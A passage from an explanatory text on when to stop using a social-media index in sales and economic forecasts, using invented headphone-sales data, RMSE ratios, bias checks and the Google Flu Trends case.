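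In this invented example, a shop's baseline forecast typically misses weekly headphone sales by 100 pairs, and the forecast with the index misses by 90. From week 14, the people posting gradually become less like the shop's customers, and the forecast with the index overestimates sales by two more pairs each week.

| Weeks (invented data) | Overestimate by the end | RMSE with index | RMSE of baseline | Ratio |
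|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–13 | 0 pairs | 90 | 100 | 0.90 |
| 14–26 | 26 pairs | 91 | 100 | 0.91 |
| 27–39 | 52 pairs | 99 | 100 | 0.99 |
| 40–52 | 78 pairs | 112 | 100 | 1.12 |
| 53–65 | 104 pairs | 129 | 100 | 1.29 |

The rule stops the forecast at the end of week 65, a year after the problem began. The forecast had been worse than the baseline since about week 35, so the shop used the less accurate one for about 30 weeks. If the shop calculated the ratio every week and compared it with the ratio 13 weeks earlier, the rule would stop the forecast in about week 54.

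Checking the direction of the errors would help more. If the forecast has no bias, its average error over 13 weeks will typically be within 25 pairs of zero, so an average overestimate of 50 deserves attention. The shop would see an overestimate that large in about week 44. It could then correct for recent errors, as Lazer and colleagues did with Google's estimates, and perhaps keep using the index.

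A faster stopping rule would throw out too many good indexes. The hypothetical unemployment index in the section on testing lowered the average squared error by 10, with a weekly standard deviation of 80. Even if that gain is real and lasting, the ratio will be above 1 by chance in about a third of 13-week periods. A firm that stopped after one bad period would almost certainly drop the index within two years. Waiting for two bad periods in a row lowers the chance of dropping it in that time to just under half. That is still high, but the firm loses little by dropping an index that improves the RMSE by only 5 per cent.

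One extraordinary week can also make a failing forecast look accurate. In one week in March 2020, the job-loss index beat the consensus by so much that the ratio would have stayed below 1 even if the index had done worse than the consensus in the other 12 weeks. The forecaster should also calculate the ratio without the week with the largest baseline error.

Google Flu Trends' average error was 1.56 times that of the forecast based on delayed CDC figures. If the gap was already that wide from August 2011, the rule would have stopped Google Flu Trends around the start of March 2012, almost a year before *Nature* reported the problem.

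After dropping the index from the forecast, the forecaster can keep calculating it privately and bring it back if it passes the same test as a new one. This requires access to the data, so the firm should consider its stopping rule when it negotiates the data contract. A firm that has committed to a year of X's Enterprise plan will keep paying after it stops using the index, and may be tempted to find reasons to keep using the index.
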